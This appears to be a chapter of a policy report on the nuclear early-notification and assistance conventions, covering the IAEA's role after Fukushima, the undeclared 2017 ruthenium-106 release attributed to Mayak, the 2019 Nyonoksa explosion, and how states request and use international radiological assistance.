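The Incident and Emergency Centre went to full staffing at 17:20 on the first day and stayed there for 54 days, with 230 people working in shifts. In the first weeks it sent governments a status report at least twice a day. It cut the reports to one a day in late April, three a week in May and one a week from July. Diplomats in Vienna had daily briefings from 14 to 23 March.

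Weather centres began modelling the plume within a day. Nobody could tell them how much material was escaping, so they assumed a standard amount. Their charts showed where the plume would go but not whether it would be dangerous. Other countries' measurements might have helped, but the first ones sent through official channels arrived on 22 March. In all, 37 countries sent data.

Journalists were frustrated that the IAEA held no press conference until 14 March, and its websites crashed repeatedly in the first two weeks. The more serious criticism was that the agency only repeated what Japan told it, and its updates from those days support this criticism. In one, reproduced in Scoop's *IAEA update on Japan Earthquake* (2011), the IAEA reported, citing TEPCO, that the explosion at Unit 1 had left the inner containment intact. The agency had no means of checking this.

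The IAEA's account describes contact with Tokyo in the early days as "difficult". Its director general, Yukiya Amano, a former Japanese diplomat, flew there on 17 March for three days. The IAEA (2011) told its Board that he had stressed the need for the highest transparency and timely official information. Prime Minister Kan promised both. Amano left liaison officers in Tokyo, and communication improved.

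The United States had about 25,000 troops in Japan, and its experts could not get enough information either. That changed after 22 March, when the two governments began regular meetings in Kan's office. Both cases suggest that in a confused emergency, meeting in person works better than filing forms on a website.

Amano's visit also gave the IAEA some evidence of its own. IAEA radiation teams took measurements from 18 March to 18 April, mostly between 20 and 80 kilometres from the plant, to check the much larger Japanese survey. They urged the authorities to combine all the readings into one contamination map. The first team arrived a week after the tsunami, when the largest releases had already happened.

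The agency responded to criticism that it merely relayed statements by saying that forecasts and assessments of consequences were outside its role at the time. This accurately describes its emergency plans but is less convincing as a legal excuse, because the Early Notification Convention lists what the IAEA must pass on and does not forbid it to add an analysis. The agency was already doing some analysis. Its update briefs included tables in red, yellow and green that showed its own view of each reactor's condition. One of its teams was considering how the accident might develop, and on 17 March the centre made its own estimate of the release so that a weather centre in Montreal could model it in more detail.

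The IAEA had a practical reason not to publish its own forecast in the first week. Nearly all its data came from Japan, and publicly contradicting the Japanese government might have made it less forthcoming. But other governments had to decide that week whether to advise their citizens to leave Japan, and several would have valued a second opinion.

### The water release, and whether the convention applied

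By early April the plant's basements were full of highly radioactive water. To make room for it, TEPCO decided on 4 April to release less contaminated water from storage into the Pacific. It had released 10,393 tons by 10 April, some of it at about 100 times the legal limit, according to Maclean's *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated*.

None of the officials who approved the release thought of telling other countries. A foreign ministry employee at the joint response office learned of the plan at about 15:30 and emailed a colleague from a mobile phone, who told foreign diplomats at their regular 16:00 briefing. An employee of the regulator saw the announcement on television, realised that somebody ought to inform the IAEA, and emailed Vienna at 17:46. The release began at 19:03, and the foreign ministry notified all embassies two minutes later.

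South Korea and China complained that they had received no advance warning of the water disposal. Japan's foreign minister replied that diplomats had been told hours beforehand, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (2011). That was true of the diplomats who attended the briefing, but three hours is too short for a neighbour to ask questions, let alone object. The regulator's spokesman apologised for causing anxiety.

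On 5 April, the day after the release began, the regulator asked the foreign ministry whether the convention applied. The ministry replied that it did not, since the water could not have radiological safety significance for another state. Judging by the estimated doses, this seems right. Officials calculated that a person who ate seafood from near the plant every day would receive about 0.6 millisieverts in a year, a quarter of the normal dose from natural sources, and the dose in Korea would be far smaller.

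Japan treated its reporting on the whole accident as voluntary, not only its reporting on the water. A footnote in the agency's report to its Board records that Japan provided its information under Article 3, which covers voluntary notification. So Japan did not treat the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl as triggering the convention's central obligation.

On the evening of 11 March, with three reactors losing their cooling, nobody could have ruled out a release that would matter abroad. The test covers releases that "may" matter abroad as well as those that do, so it would not be enough for Japan to argue that the wind blew mostly out to sea and that no other country received a harmful dose. If Japan had been reporting under Article 2, it would have owed the IAEA regular updates on the emergency, and a deliberate discharge of radioactive water would surely have belonged in them. Under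 Article 3, Japan could report the discharge late without breaking any rule.

Japan gave much earlier notice of its next discharge. It announced in April 2021 that it would release treated water from the plant, and began in August 2023, after a long IAEA review. China still banned Japanese seafood, so early notice removed the complaint about secrecy but did not prevent a dispute.

### The 2011 Action Plan

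In September 2011 the IAEA's member states unanimously adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. Under one of its twelve elements, the agency would now analyse official information in an emergency, as well as passing it on, and publish "prognoses of possible scenarios" based on evidence and its members' expertise. Two years later the General Conference confirmed that this covered every kind of nuclear or radiological emergency. States gave the agency this role by resolution, without amending either convention, which suggests that they could have given it the role before 2011.

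Later practice partly reflects this change. At Zaporizhzhya, IAEA staff judge safety conditions for themselves. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi told the United Nations Security Council that a direct hit on Iran's Bushehr reactor could require evacuation, sheltering or iodine tablets up to several hundred kilometres away. The IAEA had avoided this kind of public forecast in 2011. But Grossi's forecast concerned a hypothetical attack on a reactor whose design the agency knew well. When Iran stopped answering the agency in March 2026, it could say little about the state of Iran's sites.

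No reactor has melted down since 2011, so the IAEA has practised its new task mainly in exercises. Ten years after the accident, an official it quoted said that every exercise still showed "how far we have yet to go" in sharing information about protective measures.

The Action Plan also gave the IAEA no new right to data. If another plant lost its instruments, IAEA analysts would lack the same readings as the government concerned. They could still work out from the plant's design how long the fuel would last without cooling, and publish a range of possible reactor conditions. That would have been more useful to other governments on the night of 11 March 2011 than the assurance that water still covered the fuel.

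## What happens when a state reports nothing?

In the autumn of 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over most of Europe, and no government has acknowledged that the release came from its territory. Two years later an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed at least five people, and Russia disclosed so little about the device that other governments had to infer what it was. There is no public record that any state reported either event under the Early Notification Convention. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from radiation measurements.

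### Who can measure

Dose-rate meters, such as Geiger counters, measure the surrounding radiation from minute to minute. They are cheap enough for a country to install hundreds. They detect a dangerous plume but miss a faint one, because the steady background radiation from rock and radon gas hides it. To find a trace, a laboratory pumps air through a filter for a day or a week and then measures the radioactivity of the dust. European laboratories can detect between 0.1 and 10 microbecquerels in a cubic metre of air, according to Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. One microbecquerel is one decay about every twelve days, so the pumps must draw in a lot of air, in some cases more than 1,000 cubic metres an hour.

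| Network | Instruments | Who runs them | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty stations | Filters at up to 80 sites worldwide | The countries where they stand, for a treaty organisation in Vienna | Governments that signed the treaty, and researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Ring of Five | Filters in 22 countries | National laboratories | The laboratories, informally |
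| EURDEP, the European radiological data platform | Mostly dose-rate meters | National authorities, with the European Commission running the platform | Anyone, on a public map |
| IRMIS, the IAEA's radiation database | Mostly dose-rate meters | National authorities, with the IAEA running the database | Officials whom their governments register |
| Citizen networks such as Safecast | Portable Geiger counters | Volunteers | Anyone |

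The test-ban network is the only one of these with filters all over the world. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) built it to detect secret nuclear explosions. The treaty has never entered into force, although 184 countries had signed it by 2019. The network's raw data are confidential, and Masson and colleagues' 2017 dataset includes only CTBTO readings that others had already published.

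The Ring of Five began in the mid-1980s with laboratories in Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark. It is still an informal arrangement between scientists, so a laboratory can pass on an odd reading before its government has decided whether to announce anything.

The dose-rate networks did not help detect the ruthenium because its concentration in Europe peaked at less than 0.2 becquerels per cubic metre, while natural radon outdoors usually measures several. Volunteers with Geiger counters could not have detected it either. Safecast, which volunteers set up in Japan after Fukushima, instead collected the scattered official statements into a public timeline, *About that radioactive plume of Ru-106* (2017).

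The main weakness of all these networks is that the country with the accident usually runs the nearest instruments. The Fiji Times pointed this out about test-ban stations in 2019, when several Russian ones stopped transmitting.

### What was in the cloud

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Most European laboratories change their weekly filters on Mondays, and by the end of the day laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway had reported 1 to 10 millibecquerels per cubic metre, at least a hundred times the smallest amount their instruments could detect.

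Laboratories identify an isotope by the characteristic energies of its gamma rays. Ruthenium-106 emits no gamma rays, but it decays into rhodium-106, which does. The laboratories also looked for the other substances that usually escape with ruthenium, including strontium-90, plutonium and americium, and found nothing unusual. That ruled out a reactor accident, which would have released many substances, as Chernobyl did. The remaining candidates were a plant that reprocesses used fuel and a radioactive source made for medicine or industry.

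About 15 of the readings also contained a trace of ruthenium-103, which made it possible to date the material. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days, against 372 for ruthenium-106, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days once fuel leaves a reactor. Measured in becquerels, the ratio is roughly 2 at the start, and on the filters it was about 0.00027. That drop takes nearly 13 halvings, or about 565 days. Masson and colleagues calculated the age for several types of reactor and got 530 to 590 days. This is very young for reprocessing. The French plant at La Hague leaves fuel to cool for at least four years.

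Medical sources could not explain the cloud. Doctors treat eye tumours with small ruthenium sources, each containing less than 10 million becquerels, and the estimated release would have required about 25 million of them.

Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium came from a battery on a satellite that had burned up. But ruthenium-106 decays too fast to power a satellite for long, and space agencies had not lost such a satellite. A burning satellite would also have left more ruthenium high up than near the ground. On 2 October, the concentration was 0.17 millibecquerels per cubic metre at the observatory on the Sonnblick, a 3,105-metre Austrian mountain, and 4.9 in Klagenfurt, in the valley.

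### Where it came from

The highest reading in Europe, 176 millibecquerels, came from a station at Zimnicea in Romania on 30 September. It was high because Romania changed its filters every few hours, not because the source was there. If a cloud passes in one day and the filter runs for seven, clean air dilutes the result sevenfold. Romania's readings were hardly diluted. When Masson and colleagues converted all the measurements to the same seven-day period, the values from the Urals to southern central Europe fell into the same range.

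Romania's frequent sampling also made it possible to track the cloud. More than 30 stations detected it, starting in the east on 29 September, and it was gone by 4 October. It arrived along a front about 600 kilometres wide, and a plume has to travel a long way to become that wide.

To locate a source more exactly, analysts run a weather model that links possible releases to actual readings. The relation is simple:

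y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

y<sub>i</sub> is the reading at station i, and x<sub>j</sub> is the unknown amount released at one place during one period, j. M<sub>ij</sub>, which the weather model supplies, is the reading that one unit of release j would have caused at station i. The analysts know y and M, and they search for the releases x that best reproduce all the readings together.

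The French radiation protection institute, IRSN, used this method. In *Robustness of a reconstructed source term to meteorological data and deposition scheme* (2020), Saunier, Quélo and colleagues laid a grid of 336 possible sources over eastern Europe and western Russia. For each one they calculated the best-fitting release between 22 September and 13 October, then counted how many of more than 1,000 air readings the model reproduced to within a factor of two. The model reproduced more than 40% of the readings for sources in the southern Urals, and between 30% and 40% for a wide area from the northern Urals to western Russia. A source elsewhere in Europe was very unlikely. The only nuclear plant in the best-scoring area was Mayak. TASS had left out Mayak's 1957 accident when it called Chernobyl the country's first nuclear accident.

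The amount released is much less certain than the location. Assuming a release at Mayak, Saunier's team tried 16 combinations of weather data, fallout rules and statistical assumptions, and got totals from 115 to 581 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a thousandth of a petabecquerel). Much of the spread came from how much statistical weight they gave the highest readings. Even the best combinations matched only half the air readings to within a factor of two. *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* (Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier estimates from 130 to 1,100 terabecquerels, nearly all for a release between 23 and 26 September at or near Mayak. It also shows that fallout on the ground can be used to locate a source, though less precisely than air readings. This is useful because anyone can collect rainwater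 or soil after the event.

A release of 250 terabecquerels, a middle estimate, would be nearly 500 times the ruthenium-106 that escaped at Tomsk-7 in 1993 and about a tenth of what escaped at Mayak in 1957.

### The case for Mayak

Wind records are consistent with a release from the Mayak plant. Air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September had passed close to Mayak on 25 or 26 September, about 500 metres above the ground. Fallout samples from 26 to 28 September at Bugulma, 530 kilometres west of the plant, contained ruthenium. The ground within 20 kilometres of the plant also contained ruthenium, at up to 343 becquerels per square metre.

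The chemistry fits too, because reprocessing plants dissolve used fuel in nitric acid, and some of the ruthenium turns into a gas that the plant must trap. A failure at that stage would release ruthenium and almost nothing else. Mayak also had a reason to be handling fuel that had left the reactor unusually recently. Physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had ordered a very strong source of cerium-144 for a neutrino experiment, and Mayak was the only plant that could make one. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days, so the easiest way to make the source strong and small enough was to start with recently used fuel. Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the release. An accident that lost 7 to 10% of the ruthenium in the fuel needed for the source would have produced the cloud.

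The main weakness in the case against Mayak is that a release this large should have left more contamination near the plant than anyone has found. When a French campaign group took eight soil samples about 16 kilometres or more from Mayak in December 2017, only one had a high level of ruthenium. Masson and colleagues also point out that authorities monitor nuclear sites closely, so finding ruthenium near one proves little. They call Mayak a likely candidate, which seems to match the strength of the evidence. The release's origin in the southern Urals is well established, and the cerium explanation is plausible but circumstantial.

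Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, later measured the stable ruthenium isotopes on the same kind of filters. They found proportions consistent with fuel from civilian power reactors, which makes a source in weapons work unlikely.

### Inquiries and denials

On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for their ruthenium readings and whether they knew of a source. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 36 countries sent measurements, nine others lacked suitable equipment, and all of them denied having had an accident. Very few of the readings came from Russia. One, taken in Yekaterinburg on 1 October, showed no ruthenium, although the city is not far north of Mayak.

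Germany's environment ministry publicly asked Russia for information. On 9 October, authorities in Chelyabinsk, the region where Mayak is located, ruled out a release, and Rosatom, the state nuclear company, insisted that radiation around its plants was normal. On 13 October the IAEA posted its assessment on USIE, where only officials could read it. The agency said it could not identify the location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". A Russian energy blog leaked the document six days later and claimed it cleared Russia.

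Russia did have measurements. Its weather service, Roshydromet, had found ruthenium-106 at 76.1 millibecquerels per cubic metre at Argayash and 52.3 at Novogorny, both near Mayak, in filters from late September. The head of the service maintained that the data had been on its website since 13 October, but they drew wide attention only on 21 November, when the service called the pollution "extremely high" and put the Argayash reading at 986 times the previous month's level. That multiple means little, because the air normally contains no measurable ruthenium-106. The environment ministry then called the service's assessment "incompetent", according to The Moscow Times' *Radiation Levels Well Below Limits, Russian Agencies Say* (2017). *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reported that the service said finding the source was not its job.

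Mayak denied any involvement the same day and said it had not separated ruthenium from used fuel for many years. Rosatom argued in *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* that instruments thousands of kilometres apart had registered the ruthenium at the same time and at similar levels, which would be odd for a cloud from one plant. The Romanian series is fairly good evidence against this argument, because it shows a narrow cloud moving west over several days. Weekly filters elsewhere in Europe could not show this movement.

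Russia's Nuclear Safety Institute then set up an inquiry commission with experts from Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, Finland and Norway. It met in Moscow on 31 January and 11 April 2018. At the first meeting, IRSN (2018) argued that the release came from fuel that had cooled for about two years. According to Germany's radiation protection office, BfS (2018), the experts agreed that the release was on the order of 100 terabecquerels, that it had harmed nobody in the places where it was detected, and that the available data were not enough to locate the source. The commission also ruled out a medical source and noted that Russia's own regulator had inspected Mayak and a research institute at Dimitrovgrad and found nothing abnormal, according to its conclusions as reproduced by the University of Vienna.

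At the second meeting, the commission heard new Russian soil data but could not confirm a source (Dalton 2018, *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*). Europe's nuclear regulators asked for permission to take measurements on site, but the request "did not receive a positive answer", according to *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a record kept by their joint group, ENSREG.

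When Masson's study came out in 2019, the Russian side replied that it contained nothing new and that the inquiry had found an accidental release at Mayak inconsistent with the facts. They argued that a sudden loss of 250 terabecquerels would have shown up in the plant's automatic records and in its workers' exposure (World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*). This is a fair point, but only Russia can inspect those records. No government has declared the release.

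### Did Russia have to report the ruthenium?

If the ruthenium did come from Mayak, it came from a reprocessing plant, a type of facility on the convention's list, and it crossed dozens of borders. The only doubt is whether the release met the convention's threshold of radiological safety significance.

The doses people received did not meet the threshold. Breathing air at the highest German concentration for a week would have given a smaller dose than an hour of natural radiation, and a day at the Romanian peak would have given about the same dose as that hour.

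A lawyer arguing that the state breached the convention would start from the convention's word "could", because a state has to judge a release immediately, before anyone has measurements. IRSN estimated that an accident of this size in France would have led the authorities to shelter or evacuate people within a few kilometres of the plant and to restrict food. A plant manager who had just released a few hundred terabecquerels could not have known where rain would bring the material down, and Kazakhstan is less than 200 kilometres from Mayak.

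This argument has some force for the first hours, but "a few kilometres" is far less than 200 kilometres. Russia probably had no duty to notify, even if Mayak was the source. The plant may also never have told Moscow, and the convention has no standard for judging a government whose own operator misled it.

Nor does the convention forbid a false answer to the IAEA, and a state that denies everything escapes the follow-up duties as well.

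### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On the morning of 8 August 2019, something exploded at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Russia's defence ministry announced an explosion and fire during a test of a liquid-fuelled rocket engine, according to DFRLab's *Possible Nuclear Catastrophe in Russia Under Tight Kremlin Control* (2019). The ministry said that no radiation had been released, but the city administration of Severodvinsk, a port of about 185,000 people up to 35 kilometres away, had reported a brief rise in radiation, as Bellona noted. Two days later, Rosatom acknowledged that its employees were among the dead and that the work had involved "isotope power sources".

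Roshydromet then reported that radiation in parts of Severodvinsk had risen as much as 16-fold (DW). The rise lasted a few hours. Someone standing outdoors for three hours at the peak would have received less than a normal day's dose. The readings therefore did not mean the city was in danger, but they did show that the defence ministry's first statement was wrong.

Outsiders still did not know what had exploded. An isotope power source is a kind of battery that turns the heat of decaying material, such as plutonium-238, into electricity without a chain reaction. In a running log (2019), a meteorologist at the University of Vienna at first counted the short rise in radiation in Severodvinsk, and the absence of official orders to take iodine tablets, as signs against a reactor accident. On 26 August Roshydromet published the isotopes in its samples from the city: strontium-91, barium-139,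 barium-140 and lanthanum-140. All four are produced by fission or by the decay of its fragments. Barium-139 has a half-life of 83 minutes, so it must have formed in a chain reaction only hours before it was sampled. The meteorologist changed the assessment that day.

In October Thomas DiNanno, an American State Department official, told a United Nations committee that the explosion had followed a nuclear reaction while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea bed. The missile had lain there since a failed test the year before. The United States did not publish its evidence, but the isotopes are consistent with this account and not with a battery.

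### The stations that went silent

The test-ban network could have measured the same isotopes independently. Seven of its radionuclide stations were in Russia, and the two nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data two days after the explosion. A simulation by Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, suggested that any particles would have reached them soon afterwards (The Moscow Times, 2019). By 13 August only two of the seven were still transmitting, and two more had resumed by 20 August (Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

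Russian officials first blamed a signal failure. The foreign ministry later gave a different explanation, arguing that Russia had no obligation to share the data (Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019)). That is at least arguable, because the treaty is not in force.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of whether the outages were a coincidence. If each station were out of action a tenth of the time and the failures were independent, at least five of seven would be out together on about one day in 5,700. A fault in a shared communications link would make this far more likely, and "communication and network issues" was one of the Russian explanations. But a shared fault would not explain why the two nearest stations stopped first, or why they stopped when they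 did. The Moscow Times reported that an unnamed nuclear industry source had told a Russian news site that the stations might have been stopped on purpose, to hide the mix of isotopes from other countries. This is unproven, but it is the most natural explanation of the sequence.

If that was the purpose, it failed, because Russia's own weather service published the isotopes within the month. The government may not have coordinated its agencies any better in 2019 than in 2017.

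### Did Russia have to report Nyonoksa?

Rosatom's phrase has legal consequences, whether or not Rosatom considered them. Article 1 covers isotope batteries in space objects but apparently not in missiles. Its list does include submarine reactors, and so presumably missile reactors. Russia could reply that a nuclear-powered missile is a weapon and that the states that negotiated the convention in 1986 deliberately left weapons out. That reply is weak, because the weapons they left off the list were warheads.

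Even so, the accident probably did not meet the threshold. The radiation in Severodvinsk fell back within hours, and Finland, the nearest foreign country, is more than 400 kilometres away. A missile's reactor also contains far less radioactive material than a power station's. Norway found a trace of iodine-131 near its northern border in the following days but could not link it to the explosion, because such traces turn up there several times a year.

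Russia's silence is harder to reconcile with the broader Soviet promise of 1986, which had no significance threshold. There is no sign that anyone in Moscow treated that promise as relevant in 2019.

### Knowledge without admission

Within about a week of the first ruthenium reading, European governments knew that the cloud was harmless, no reactor had failed and the source was probably in the southern Urals. They could tell people that their food was safe without waiting for Russia to report. These methods all depend on material crossing a border, and an AI accident may not release any.

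Foreign instruments did much less for the people close to the accident, who were at greatest risk. If Mayak lost as much ruthenium as the models suggest, people a few kilometres away may have needed shelter or clean food. Nobody abroad can tell whether they got either. In 2019 Russian doctors told The Moscow Times that nobody had warned them their patients came from a nuclear accident.

No foreign government could make Russia correct its account of either event. Russia has opted out of the convention's court and arbitration procedures, and the doses abroad were so small that other states would have had hardly any damage to claim for. Access to the plant would have been more useful than compensation, and only Russia could grant it. Because nobody has admitted to the ruthenium release, operators of other reprocessing plants cannot find out which step failed or whether their own plants have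 the same fault.

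## Who sends help, and on what terms?

Foreign specialists could have examined Mayak in 2017 only if Russia had let them in. The Assistance Convention gives governments a quick way to invite them, but a government has to ask first.

### Asking and answering

Any party may ask for help, whether or not the accident began on its territory, according to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2019). If the treaty had existed in April 1986, Sweden could have used it to get help with Soviet fallout. A state can ask another party directly or go through the IAEA. It should specify what it needs or, if it doesn't yet know, work that out with the helper.

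A government that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms. It may refuse, but it must, within its means, tell the IAEA in advance which experts, equipment and materials it could make available.

The IAEA must respond to a request from any of its member states, even one that has not joined the convention. This clause has mattered a good deal. Brazil and Georgia received foreign help with radioactive sources before they joined, and so did Honduras, which still hasn't joined.

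A state may also ask another to treat its patients or temporarily house its people. A small country whose capital was under a radioactive plume could use this article to move families abroad, if a neighbour agreed to take them in.

### Orders, money and secrets

As in the 1984 guidelines, the host directs the work, and a leader from the sending side supervises that side's people and equipment. If patients go abroad, the country that treats them coordinates their care. The host must also protect the foreign staff and return their equipment, decontaminated if possible.

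A helper deciding whether to work free must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities, as well as where the accident began. The last factor partly answers Luxembourg's complaint in 1986 that a state could contaminate its neighbour and then bill it for the clean-up, but the helper only has to consider that factor. Luxembourg joined the treaty on 26 September 2000, fourteen years after its adoption.

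If the help is not free, the requesting state must reimburse the helper promptly. The United States has declared that it expects repayment unless it explicitly says otherwise.

Both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance. The helper must also make every effort to coordinate with the host before telling the public about its work. These rules probably make governments more willing to accept foreign help, but they may also prevent a foreign engineer who learns why a plant failed from warning the operators of similar plants.

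### The clauses states reject

Under Article 8, the host may not arrest or sue foreign helpers for what they do on duty, tax them for that work, or seize their equipment. Under Article 10, the host also gives up its own claims against the helpers, deals with claims from others, and pays compensation if a helper dies or equipment is lost. If a careless foreign crew drops a container and contaminates a farm, the farmer's claim goes to the host government. Article 10 makes an exception for wilful misconduct.

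States may opt out of these protections, and many have. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database give the following totals.

| Subject | Parties that reject or limit the rule |
|---|---|
| Arbitration and the International Court of Justice (Article 13) | 36 |
| Immunity and tax exemption (Article 8) | 34 |
| Claims and compensation (Article 10) | 33 |

Twenty parties appear in all three rows. Some of the limits are small. Japan's applies only to certain taxes, and Austria, China and Finland withdraw the protection against claims only if the helper was grossly negligent. But Canada, France, India, South Korea and Spain, which all have large nuclear industries, have rejected both kinds of protection entirely.

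These opt-outs matter most when the state that made them needs help. If France called in Swedish or American engineers, the treaty would not protect them from French courts, and the United States has declared that it will treat French helpers the same way. A host can still grant protection case by case, but its lawyers have to negotiate it during the emergency. A government that asked a foreign AI company for help would probably face the same demand for legal protection.

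### RANET

States register the help they could send in the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET). Member states decided to create it in 2000, and in 2016 Denmark became the thirtieth country to join (IAEA, 2016). By March 2024, 43 countries had joined (Gulf Today, 2024), about a third of the states bound by the convention. Many of the others have little to offer, but they too must tell the agency what they have.

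IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists eight kinds of help:

- measuring radiation in the field
- taking and analysing samples
- estimating the doses people have received
- treating patients and advising their doctors
- finding and recovering lost sources
- decontamination
- assessing the danger to the public and advising on protective measures
- assessing a damaged nuclear installation

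Only the last is specific to nuclear plants, and it can include robots and drones for areas too dangerous for people. Countries can provide some of the other help without sending anyone abroad. For example, a laboratory can estimate a patient's radiation dose from damaged chromosomes in a blood sample sent by courier.

The United Arab Emirates registered five of the eight kinds of assistance. Its entry covers the nuclear regulator, two hospitals, a quality-control body and Nawah, the company that operates the Barakah plant. Any request must go through the country's own approval process. A state that registers tells the agency what help it has and whom to ask, but does not commit to sending it.

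A request normally goes to the Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC), which forwards it to the competent authorities of states that may be able to help. They reply with what they could send and how soon. The IEC then draws up an Assistance Action Plan with the host and the helpers, covering the tasks, people, equipment, transport and financial terms. The team leaves once everyone has agreed to the plan.

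The IAEA rehearses requests for help in ConvEx-2b exercises, in which some countries play the state with the accident and others respond under time pressure. In June 2025, field teams from eight countries, including Canada, France, Israel and the United States, went to Cernavodă to practise measuring radiation after a simulated request from Romania. The IAEA is now revising the RANET manual and the templates for action plans because of recent requests for equipment. The current versions seem to suit a team that visits for a week better than a supply operation that lasts for years.

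### How often states have used it

The IAEA's annual report for 2019 gives figures for each year from 2005, when the IEC opened.

| 2005 to 2019 | Total |
|---|---|
| Events the agency recorded | 3,065 |
| Events to which the IEC responded | 486 |
| Offers of help ("good offices") by the agency | 124 |
| Assistance missions | 22 |

There were about three missions every two years, with never more than three in a year and none in 2015 or 2017. The number of recorded events rose by about half between the first seven years and the last eight, probably because reporting improved, but the number of missions hardly changed. The count probably leaves out a lot of smaller help, such as advice by telephone.

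Most known requests for help concern lost or misused radioactive sources, which are small metal capsules from hospitals, factories and old generators. They look like scrap, and the people who pick them up seldom know what they are. The country asking for help may have only a few specialists.

On 13 September 1987 two men took a caesium-137 source from a radiotherapy machine in an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil. They sold it to a scrapyard, where people opened it and shared out the glowing powder. A physicist identified the radiation on 29 September. Brazil, which had signed but not ratified the assistance convention, sought help through the IAEA. Specialists from several countries, including Argentina and the United States, went to advise the Brazilian doctors.

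Brazilian staff did most of the work. They checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. Many of the worst affected took Prussian blue, a dye that binds caesium in the gut and speeds its removal from the body. Doctors also gave eight patients a new drug meant to revive the bone marrow. The four people who died within a month of the accident's discovery had all received it. Foreign help could not make up for the sixteen days in which nobody knew there had been an accident. Brazil has since joined RANET as a helper, and the IAEA quotes a Brazilian official on the expertise the country can now offer others.

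In December 2001, three men gathering firewood near the Georgian village of Lia found two hot metal cylinders and spent the night beside them for warmth. The cylinders were strontium-90 heat sources from abandoned Soviet generators, each with an activity of roughly 1,300 terabecquerels. All three fell ill within hours.

Georgia asked the IAEA for help in early January 2002. The agency sent experts to examine the patients and plan the recovery. In early February a Georgian team collected the cylinders in a lead-lined container, working in turns of less than a minute each. Two of the men had severe burns on their backs and went abroad for treatment. One was treated at a military hospital near Paris and recovered, while the other was treated in Moscow and died in May 2004. Georgia joined the convention only in 2018.

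In December 2005 a worker at a construction site in Nueva Aldea, Chile, picked up an iridium-192 source that had fallen out of a device for inspecting welds, and put it in his back pocket. Chile had ratified the 1986 assistance convention the year before, and it asked the IAEA for help within days. About two weeks after the accident, the patient flew to a hospital near Paris.

Local radiation burns are hard to treat because tissue that looks healthy may die weeks later. The French team calculated how the dose had spread through the man's body, and surgeons used the result to decide how much tissue to remove. They then injected stem cells grown from his own bone marrow, the first time anyone had treated a radiation burn this way, and the wound healed. Few hospitals could have done this, which is the best argument for a network that keeps track of them.

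In a smaller case in October 2010, a Mexican RANET team inspected a caesium-137 source recovered in San Pedro Sula, Honduras.

**Ukraine since 2022.** Ukraine's request is the largest and the least like the others. In April 2022 it sent the IAEA a long list of equipment, including radiation monitors, protective clothing and diesel generators. Rafael Grossi took a first consignment to Chernobyl on 26 April, the anniversary of the accident. More than a hundred deliveries have followed, and other governments have paid for much of the equipment. The list has grown to include vehicles, spare parts and medical supplies.

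The equipment has helped staff keep working and measuring, but it cannot stop the shelling or restore a power line. The drafters of 1986 had in mind an accident that would end, but the convention sets no time limit, and its loose wording on what counts as help has allowed the IAEA to run a supply programme for years without an amendment.

### The help Japan took in 2011

Japan accepted a great deal of foreign help after the tsunami, and most of the help at the reactors came directly from other governments or from companies. The United States lent barges of fresh water to replace the seawater that was corroding the reactors. It also mapped the fallout from the air with the Japanese authorities, and its nuclear regulator sent engineers to Tokyo. South Korea sent boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps prevent a new chain reaction. American robots were the first to enter the damaged reactor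 buildings, and TEPCO hired a French and an American company to build a plant to clean the contaminated water.

The IAEA's own contribution was modest by comparison. It sent radiation teams, as well as experts to advise on contaminated food. Its chart shows only one assistance mission for all of 2011, so it cannot have counted all of these visits as assistance missions. The chart therefore includes at most one mission for the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl, although governments had created the assistance system because of Chernobyl.

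Japan had other ways to get help. American forces were already in the country, the two governments had an alliance, and a commercial contract gave TEPCO more control than a treaty request would have. A country without allied forces on its soil or the money to hire foreign companies would not have had those options.

### Little need, or reluctance?

Countries with large nuclear industries have good reasons not to ask for help under the Assistance Convention. They employ most of the world's specialists, so they can deal with a lost radioactive source themselves, and their operators can borrow equipment from one another. For a reactor accident, they would probably go first to an ally or to the company that designed the plant.

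Some governments have also been reluctant to accept foreign help. The Soviet navy did not ask Norway to help the Komsomolets, and after the Kursk sank, Russia took four days to accept British and Norwegian rescuers. Neither submarine accident was a radiological emergency in the treaty's sense, but governments that hesitate to let foreigners near a sinking submarine will probably hesitate to let them near a reactor. The opt-outs from immunity also suggest reluctance, since a state that expected to invite foreign teams would have reason to offer them legal protection.

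The agency made nearly six offers of help for every mission, but its figures don't show whether states declined because they were coping well or because they didn't want visitors. Lack of need probably explains most of the refusals over lost radioactive sources, since offers take the agency little effort and missions go mostly to countries with few specialists.

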